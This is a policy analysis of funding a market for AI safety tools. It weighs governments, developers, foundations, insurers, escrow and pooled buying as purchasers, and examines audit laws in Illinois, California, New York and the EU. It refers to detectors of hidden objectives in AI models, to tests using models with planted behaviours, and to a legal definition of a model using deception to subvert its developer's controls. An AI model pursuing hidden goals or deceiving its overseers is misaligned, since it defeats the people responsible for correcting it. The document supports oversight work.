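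The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, reported on the failure in 2007. It found that the department had signed while the vaccine was at a very early stage, and that VaxGen had taken unrealistic risks in accepting the terms. VaxGen also hadn't known at the start what data the FDA would require before allowing emergency use. These findings don't suggest that the department wanted the vaccine to fail, but the FDA belongs to the same department as the buyer, so a start-up would find it hard to tell whether the FDA had rejected its product on the merits or because rejection suited the buyer.

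The government had already set aside money to buy VaxGen's anthrax vaccine, but the company had to finance years of development itself, and the deal ended when it missed a deadline. Congress responded in late 2006 by allowing larger payments for milestones reached before delivery, and by creating an agency to fund the later stages of development. An agency buying an audit tool would need both powers. It would also need a fund that lasts several years, which no agency has for AI safety tools.

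Britain has shown more interest in funding the research, but through short programmes. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced more than £15 million for alignment research in July 2025. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Short programmes are normal for a grant-maker, but a start-up that will need a customer in five years can't plan its business around them.

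### AI developers

The largest developers could easily afford the tool. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. At that rate, $122 million is less than a day's revenue.

Their record on voluntary promises is weaker. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on aligning very capable AI. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that share and that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. By then both team leaders had left and OpenAI had disbanded the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, said publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power.

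From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that it had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company reasoned that pausing alone would do little good while rivals carried on. That may well be right, but a rival's progress could also lead a company to see a purchase commitment as dispensable.

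Neither promise was a contract that an outsider could sue over, and Anthropic had always said it might revise its policy. The same companies sign enforceable agreements for computing worth billions of dollars. The broken and revised pledges are good evidence against relying on a developer's announcement, but much weaker evidence that a developer would default on a signed contract to pay for 50 audits a year.

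A contract wouldn't remove the developer's conflict of interest, because the tool is used to evaluate the developer's own models. If the detector found a hidden objective and the developer had to delay a model that would have earned $500 million a month, one month's delay would cost it about four times the whole fund. The developer therefore has a reason to prefer a detector that finds little, and it can make a good one fail by granting access slowly. Buying unlearning tools creates a similar problem.

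Developers can reduce the conflict by handing the money and the decisions to an outside organisation, as they have done on a small scale. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes a pool of more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors. Meridian Prime administers the pool, which awards research grants. Its latest call for proposals closed in January 2025. A commitment to buy the audit tool would need about 12 times as much money as this pool.

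### Foundations

Foundations are the easiest buyers to imagine. CGD points out that philanthropists can make commitments that outlast annual budgets and election cycles. Foundations also don't build AI models, so they wouldn't be embarrassed by flaws a safety tool finds, unless their money comes from a company that builds them.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest funders of AI safety research. Most of its money comes from one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, so its commitments depend largely on what they continue to value. In 2024 their foundation, Good Ventures, decided to stop funding several causes. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. That is a smaller conflict of interest than running the company, but suppliers of rival tools would notice it.

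AI safety researchers have already lost a large donor. In 2022, the FTX Future Fund promised grants for AI safety and other causes with money from the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. When FTX collapsed that November, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it probably couldn't honour many of the promised grants. The bankrupt company also tried to recover some past donations.

The OpenAI Foundation has far more money and a more serious conflict of interest. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation held about 26% of the company, a stake then worth roughly $130 billion. It pledged an initial $25 billion to health and to "AI resilience", which could cover safety tools. But it also controls OpenAI, and the tools it bought might reduce the value of its stake, which is its main asset.

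Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, but without specifying a product or date. Most of that wealth is in Anthropic shares, whose price could fall just when an audit tool found something alarming. If a donor backed a $122 million commitment with $300 million of shares, a 60% fall in the share price would leave too little to cover it. Donors with this kind of wealth should sell enough shares at signing to deposit the full amount in cash.

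American tax rules also limit how long a private foundation can wait to pay. It must normally distribute about 5% of its assets each year. With the tax authority's approval, it can count money set aside for a specific project toward that requirement, but it must generally pay the money out within five years. Five years would cover the three years of development in the earlier example, but only part of the five years of upkeep that follow. The foundation could probably avoid the limit by giving the money to an independent charity that runs the commitment.

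### Insurers and corporate users

An insurer that covers AI developers would gain from an accurate detector, because it could charge more for risky models or refuse to cover them. American car insurers similarly fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars. The insurers want the tests to be accurate because they pay for the accidents.

Insurers may be good customers for a finished tool, but they are unlikely to fund its development. They usually sell cover a year at a time, and excluding a risk is cheaper than paying for research on it. In 2025, several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from their policies. Hidden objectives also have no claims history, so an insurer can't yet estimate how much a detector would save it.

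Banks, hospitals and other heavy users of AI also want sound models, and they have no reason to prefer a weak test. Twelve companies paying Frontier's minimum of $10 million each would nearly cover the audit tool. But Frontier's members can count the tons of carbon removed towards their own climate targets. A bank that paid for audits of another company's models would get only a small share of the benefit, and its competitors would get the same share free.

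### Escrow, trustees and a bank for commitments

With an escrow account, the buyer deposits the money with a bank when it signs the contract. The bank may release the money only when the certifier signs a statement that the tool has passed, or when the commitment expires. The contract should leave the interest in the account and name another use for any leftover money, such as grants for research on the same problem. The buyer then gains nothing if the tool fails, and can't withdraw the money if it later changes its mind about AI safety.

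Escrow costs the buyer some investment income. Suppose a foundation could earn 8% a year on its ordinary investments but only 5% in escrow. Locking up $105 million for three years would cost the foundation about $11 million. Escrow would let it offer $122 million instead of the $152 million that investors would want if they saw an 80% chance of being paid for a working tool. But the tool has only a one-in-four chance of working, and the foundation pays only if it does, so the average saving is about $8 million. On these assumptions, escrow saves money only if investors would otherwise put the chance of payment for a working tool below about 74%.

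A trusted buyer might therefore prefer a standby letter of credit, in which a bank promises to pay the supplier when it receives the certifier's statement and then collects from the buyer. If the bank charged 1% of the sum each year, three years would cost less than $4 million. The bank would demand a higher fee or a deposit from a financially weaker buyer, so suppliers could use its quote as an independent assessment of the buyer's finances. However, a letter of credit leaves the buyer better off if the tool fails, because the buyer keeps the money. Escrow avoids this problem if leftover money is committed to a named use.

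Besides holding money, a trustee can replace a certifier that closes, approve an extension, and defend the suppliers' interests after the buyer has turned to other work. In the vaccine pilot, the World Bank held the donors' funds in trust and committed to pay Gavi on schedule even if a donor paid late or defaulted. Suppliers therefore had to trust one very creditworthy institution instead of six donors.

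The World Bank is an unlikely trustee for an AI audit tool because its mandate is economic development. CGD notes that many possible commitments fall outside a development bank's mandate or are too small to justify their own trust fund. It proposes a standing institution, called an "AMC bank", to write standard contracts, hold funders' money, arrange independent verification and make the payments.

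Such a bank would suit small commitments best, since each one could reuse the same contract and staff. It would build a reputation, which a one-off fund can't do. CGD acknowledges that the bank would take time to build and that nobody has settled who would host it. CGD is appealing to donors whose money comes from the AI boom, so a bank that also bought AI safety tools would have to keep those donors off the committees that choose tools and certifiers. Until the bank exists, a funder could use a commercial escrow agent and an independent charity as trustee.

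### Buying together

Pooling can protect a supplier against the loss of any one buyer if the pledges add up to more than the full sum. Suppose six companies each pledge a sixth of the $122 million, and each independently has a 90% chance of still paying in five years. The chance that all six pay is 53%. If each pledges a fifth instead, any five can cover the full sum, and the chance that at least five pay is 89%. The pool would have to return the surplus if nobody dropped out.

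That calculation assumes the buyers drop out for unrelated reasons. AI developers might all cut back at once during a downturn or a race for computing power. A pool that mixed foundations, a government and companies from other industries would be more reliable than one of six developers.

Competition law is a second reason to mix the buyers. Rivals that buy together could force the supplier's price down, which would recreate hold-up, or use their meetings to learn about each other's release plans. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, joint purchasing is unlikely to cause concern if the members' combined share is at most 15% of both the market where they buy and the market where they sell. The leading AI developers would be almost the only companies whose frontier models need auditing, so their pool would far exceed 15%. That wouldn't make the pool illegal, but its members would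 have to show that it does little harm. American antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidance on collaboration between competitors in December 2024.

An outside administrator can reduce the risk. It would set the price and specification after consulting suppliers, and each developer would share its release dates only with the administrator. Developers would remain free to buy other tools. Frontier works in a similar way: its staff negotiate one price, and each member signs its own contract. But Frontier is a subsidiary of Stripe, one of the buyers, and a pool for AI safety tools shouldn't belong to any developer.

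### The buyers compared

The ratings below are judgements, and a carefully written contract could improve most of them.

| Buyer | Money set aside | Enforceable | Exists and cares in five years | No gain from failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US agency with an annual budget | No | Only for money already voted | Exists, but priorities change | Mostly |
| US agency with a multi-year fund | Yes, unless Congress redirects it | Partly, since the agency can terminate | As above | Mostly |
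| AI developer | Not normally | Yes, if it signs a contract | Probably exists; may care less under competition | No |
| Independent foundation | If it chooses | Yes, once suppliers register | Depends on a few donors | If leftover money goes elsewhere |
| Donor with shares in a developer | Only after selling shares | As above | Wealth tied to the developer | No |
| Insurer | No | Yes, if it signs | Exists, but may stop covering AI | Yes |
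| Corporate users | No | Only what they have signed | Some will leave | Mostly |
| Foundations' cash in escrow, with an independent trustee | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the sum deposited | Yes |

The most credible arrangement starts with one or two independent foundations that deposit the cost of development in cash. Donors with shares in OpenAI or Anthropic could add money on the same terms, provided they give up any say over the specification, the certifier and the leftover funds. A government could contribute what its current budget allows, but its technical staff would be at least as useful as its money, for instance in helping to write the test.

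Each developer would instead sign an agreement to give the supplier and certifier access to its models by a set date, and to pay the fund for every month of delay. Developers could also contribute to the annual upkeep fee once the tool worked. The supplier would still depend on developers' goodwill to earn its main reward, but not to be paid once it had earned it.

A foundation can't move money in escrow to a better idea, which is a drawback because AI safety research changes direction quickly. A foundation that doubted its own specification could deposit $10 million for a small first milestone and the rest only after a team passed it. This would leave the team relying on a promise for most of its reward, so the foundation should sign the terms of the larger payment at the start and deposit the money within, say, 60 days of the pass.

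## Audit mandates and voluntary commitments as sources of demand

Someone has to keep paying for a safety tool after a purchase commitment ends, so Frontier now looks for foreseeable demand from policy before it signs a contract. For an audit tool, the most obvious source of that demand is an audit mandate, a law that requires AI developers to have their models or practices independently audited. Legislators passed several laws on AI audits in 2026. But a law that requires only an auditor's signature gives auditors work without creating demand for tools, because the auditor can sign after reading some documents.

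### The Illinois audit

Illinois, New York and California all have laws on frontier models, but only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois bill, SB 315, passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it in July. From January 2028, companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year.

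The Senate's text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the House doesn't appear to have amended, requires the developer to publish a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with this requirement and the Act's other main duties, assesses the developer's internal controls, describes the audit's methods, and signs the report. The Act doesn't name any tool or test.

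A developer's framework could still commit it to using a particular tool. The framework must describe how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices" and how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. If a developer promised that third parties would examine every new model with a detector of hidden objectives, the state could fine it for breaking that promise. But the developer decides what to promise, and its lawyers will probably advise it to promise little.

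The Act might even discourage a developer from buying a good detector. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. Such incidents include a model using deception to subvert the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A hidden objective wouldn't meet that definition by itself, but detecting one could start an investigation that uncovers an incident the developer would otherwise not have known to report.

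The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for its work, although the developer can require on-site review and forbid copying. A developer could argue that the model's parameters aren't necessary for checking compliance. The fine for skipping the audit is at most $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. At its reported revenue of $65 billion a year, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. Bad publicity may matter more than the fine, since the developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days.

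### California and New York

California's governor signed two audit laws in September 2026. The first, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to set the rules for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants must state the technologies and methods they propose to use, and designated organisations must summarise their methods for the agency and the legislature every year. A toolmaker would therefore have a list of likely customers and some idea of what they already use.

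But SB 813 says explicitly that no developer has to hire one of these organisations or have an audit. The main incentive to have one comes from the risk of lawsuits. If someone sues a developer over harm caused by its model, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence. That might persuade a cautious developer to pay for a thorough audit, since a superficial one would be easy to attack in court. An earlier version, which a California Assembly committee analysed, also covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard". This could have created demand for tools that exceed the legal minimum, but the final law leaves it out.

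The second law regulates auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, and after that only registered auditors may sell the audits the law covers. The law's rules on independence should make an auditor's signature more trustworthy, but they don't require auditors to use better tools.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, does not require developers to get an auditor's sign-off. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups it with California's earlier frontier law and parts of the European Union's AI Act as rules that generally require developers to assess risks and disclose what they find. A developer might buy a tool to improve its assessment, but these disclosure duties don't require it to.

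### The European Union and the White House accord

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a tool. Under Article 55, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". If a detector of hidden objectives became the state of the art, a developer that ignored it would have trouble defending its evaluation. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of $65 billion, the maximum fine is nearly $2 billion.

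The Commission and the courts have yet to interpret "state of the art", so the phrase has no fixed meaning and a supplier can't borrow money against it. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, adds some detail, and developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to use independent external evaluators for their riskiest models, with exceptions such as when they can't find a qualified one. The code mentions evaluations that use models with planted behaviours as one possible method, which is close to the acceptance test for the audit tool, but it doesn't require anyone to examine a model's internals. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

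The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed in September 2026, is a "voluntary, nonbinding pledge", according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*. Each company agrees to have technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord as saying that the auditor or evaluator assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The result of that assessment is a sign-off.

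The developer's own controls are a more promising source of demand, because the accord commits companies to monitor the alignment of their models during training and deployment. A developer could buy a detector for that purpose, or decide that its existing tests are enough. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't specify a single testing method, but the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. If they endorsed a detector, it could count as an industry-consensus best practice in Illinois, and developers would then have to explain how their frameworks took it into account. But the companies would be deciding whether to endorse a tool that examines their own models.

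### Laws that might create a market for unlearning

The law creates some demand for removing personal records from models, but almost none for removing hazardous knowledge.

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people require a company to erase their personal data in many circumstances. Regulators disagree about whether this applies to a trained model. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a large language model doesn't store personal data, so the right covers the company's files and the system's outputs but not the model itself. That December, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, took the stricter view that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of anyone extracting the data is insignificant. It added that regulators could order a company to erase an unlawfully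 trained model. California amended its privacy law in 2024 to specify that AI systems can contain personal information.

If Hamburg is right, the GDPR gives developers no reason to buy unlearning. If the Board is right, a certificate with a small ε would be valuable evidence, but no seller can offer one for a large language model yet, and developers have cheaper options. They can block answers about a person or leave the record out of the next training run. The GDPR normally gives a company one month to respond to a request, or up to three if the request is complex. A frontier developer will often release its next model within that time, but the record stays if that model is only the old one with more training.

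In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered several companies to delete models built on improperly obtained data. The photo app Everalbum had to delete its facial-recognition models in 2021, and WW, formerly Weight Watchers, had to delete algorithms trained on children's data in 2022. None of these cases involved a frontier language model. The largest recent settlement over training data, Anthropic's $1.5 billion agreement with authors in 2025, required the company to destroy pirated copies of books but not its models. Orders to delete whole models create demand for unlearning only if regulators accept removing the data's influence from a model as a substitute. If they did, developers of expensive models would have a strong reason to buy unlearning tools. A funder considering a commitment for certified unlearning should therefore ask regulators what evidence they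 would accept before writing the specification.

Hazardous knowledge is different because nobody has a legal right to its removal. A developer in Illinois could list unlearning or data filtering among its safeguards, and the EU's code gives filtering as an example of a safeguard, but neither the Illinois Act nor the code requires these methods. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in a substantially similar form, so a seller would struggle to argue that the Act made it necessary to remove knowledge drawn from published biology papers. The purchase commitment would probably be the only source of demand for this product for years.

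### What New York City's mandate achieved

A mandate should reach even companies that would never volunteer. New York City tried one with Local Law 144, which it began enforcing in July 2023. Employers that use automated software to screen job candidates must have an independent auditor check it for bias each year and must post a summary of the results.

In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for these audits on the websites of 391 employers and found only 18. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer with no posted audit is exempt or breaking the law, which is why the paper has that title. The law applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The employer decides whether its software does, so an employer that dislikes its audit results can conclude that it never needed an audit.

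The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found that it depended mostly on complaints. The city had received only two complaints in two years, partly because its telephone service misdirected calls, including three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. When the Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies, they found at least 17 possible cases.

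The Illinois audit requirement should achieve better coverage. It applies to a handful of very large companies, which can't plausibly claim not to know whether they are developing a frontier model. The companies must send their audit reports to the state, which will also publish a list of those that have filed the required disclosure statements. It is unlikely that 95% of them will fail to produce an audit.

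The content of New York City's audits is a bigger worry for a toolmaker. The auditor mainly divides each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. If the software picks 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law doesn't set a pass mark, and an auditor can do the arithmetic in a spreadsheet, so even perfect compliance would have created no demand for a better way to find bias. The Illinois mandate could have the same result if auditors there settle on document reviews in 2028.

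### The case for each, and how they interact

Unlike a foundation's purchase commitment, a good mandate makes developers pay for audits of their own products and doesn't depend on a donor's continued interest. It can also compel a reluctant developer to give access to its models, which a foundation can only request.

Lawmakers can change their minds too. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in third-party auditing, among other areas, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In November, one of its sponsors released a summary of a revised version that would let more protective state laws stand. The full revised text isn't out, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can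 Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which laws count as more protective. In Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), a Utah legislator objects to a proposed federal bill's three-year ban on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI". The Illinois Act allows a federal replacement only if that replacement also requires equivalent independent audits.

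An advance purchase commitment can start before legislators agree on a mandate, and it can pay for a tool that finds 90% of planted objectives even if the law would accept far less. Its strongest advantage over a mandate is that it can pay for the research needed to develop a tool. Few legislators will require auditors to use a detector that doesn't exist, and the cellulosic ethanol targets show how badly such a requirement can go.

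That suggests starting with a commitment that pays for a tool and a public record of its test results. Lawmakers or the EU's regulators could then require that level of performance. However, research that starts in 2027 and takes three years will produce a tool in 2030, after two rounds of Illinois audits, and by then auditors and developers will have settled habits. A funder could reduce this problem by paying a few auditors to try existing interpretability tools in 2028 and 2029, even if the tools find little, so that the methods in the first reports go beyond interviews.

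If a mandate for such a tool is already likely, the commitment may be unnecessary. Investors who were confident that every frontier model would need an internal examination from 2030 would pay for the detector themselves. The funder therefore needs to estimate how confident investors are. Investors who see a 30% chance of such a mandate would need more than three times the usual reward to rely on it.

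### The audit tool's sales under each arrangement

Suppose the audit tool from the pricing examples is ready in 2030. As before, five developers together release 30 models a year, upkeep costs $1 million a year, each audit costs $26,000 to run, and the supplier needs about $36 million a year for five years to reward its investors. The numbers of audits below are invented, on the assumption that the tool works.

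Under the current Illinois mandate alone, five developers each buy one compliance audit per year. If one of the five auditors used the tool on its client's six models, the supplier would have to charge about $6 million per model to recover its development costs. No auditor would pay that when a document review satisfies the law, so nobody would build the tool. A stronger law that required the tool for all 30 models would lower the price to about $1.2 million per model, or $7 million a year per developer, which the developers could easily afford. But investors who saw only a 30% chance of the stronger law would want a price of about $4 million per model.

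With only a commitment, a foundation pays the $36 million a year from 2030 to 2034. If three developers cooperate, auditors use the tool on 18 models a year. After 2034, the remaining customers have to cover the upkeep. The break-even price is about $82,000 per audit at 18 audits a year. It rises to $109,000 if one developer leaves and to $193,000 if another does, so each departure makes the next more likely.

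In the third case, the commitment starts in 2030 and a law requires a tool of the same quality from 2032. All five developers must then have their models audited, and once the development cost is paid off, the price can fall to about $59,000. The commitment could include a clause that makes developers pay the annual fee once the law takes effect, so the foundation would pay for only two of the five years.

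| | Mandate only, as in Illinois | Commitment only | Commitment, then mandate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Audits with the tool, 2030–2034 | 0 | 90 | 126 |
| Audits with the tool, 2035–2039 | 0 | 60, if two developers stay | 150 |
| Foundation pays | Nothing | About $180 million | About $73 million |
| Developers pay towards development | Nothing | Nothing | About $109 million |

The last column depends on a law that nobody has proposed. The foundation would still have to set aside enough money for all five years, since the supplier's investors won't accept a promise that depends on a legislature. If the law has a 30% chance of taking effect on time, the clause saves the foundation about $33 million on average. It also removes most of the risk of paying for something that a mandate would have made others pay for anyway.

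### A law written around one product

If the commitment succeeds, it could also distort later legislation. A supplier with the only approved detector would gain greatly from a law that made it compulsory, and would be better placed than anyone to advise on the wording. The regulated companies will also give advice. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that legislators adopted amendments on auditors' qualifications and the content of audits partly to answer concerns from Anthropic. Clearer rules on auditors may well have improved the law, but a developer could also argue for an audit that never examines the model's internals.

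Table saw makers have had a similar dispute. SawStop sells a saw whose blade stops almost instantly when it touches skin, and in 2003 its inventor petitioned the US Consumer Product Safety Commission to require such a system on all table saws. The commission later proposed a rule that didn't name a technology but limited how deeply a saw could cut a person who touched the blade. Competitors still objected that SawStop's patents would give it a monopoly, and a patent ruling had already forced Bosch to stop selling a rival saw in the United States. In 2024, SawStop offered to give up a key patent if the rule took effect.

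A funder can negotiate protections against a future mandate while the supplier still needs its money. If any law requires a tool of this kind, the contract should oblige the supplier to license its patents to competitors on set terms, and the price cap should stay in force for as long as the requirement does. Without the cap, a subsidised supplier could charge monopoly prices to customers who are legally required to use such a tool.

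The law should refer to a performance test and leave the choice of tool to the auditor. The certifier's test would be a natural starting point, but a public body would need to take it over and update it, because a test designed around the first supplier's detector will tend to favour that detector. The foundation should be careful about promoting the law, because American tax rules penalise private foundations that spend money on lobbying. It may still publish balanced research, such as the results of every tool that has taken the test.
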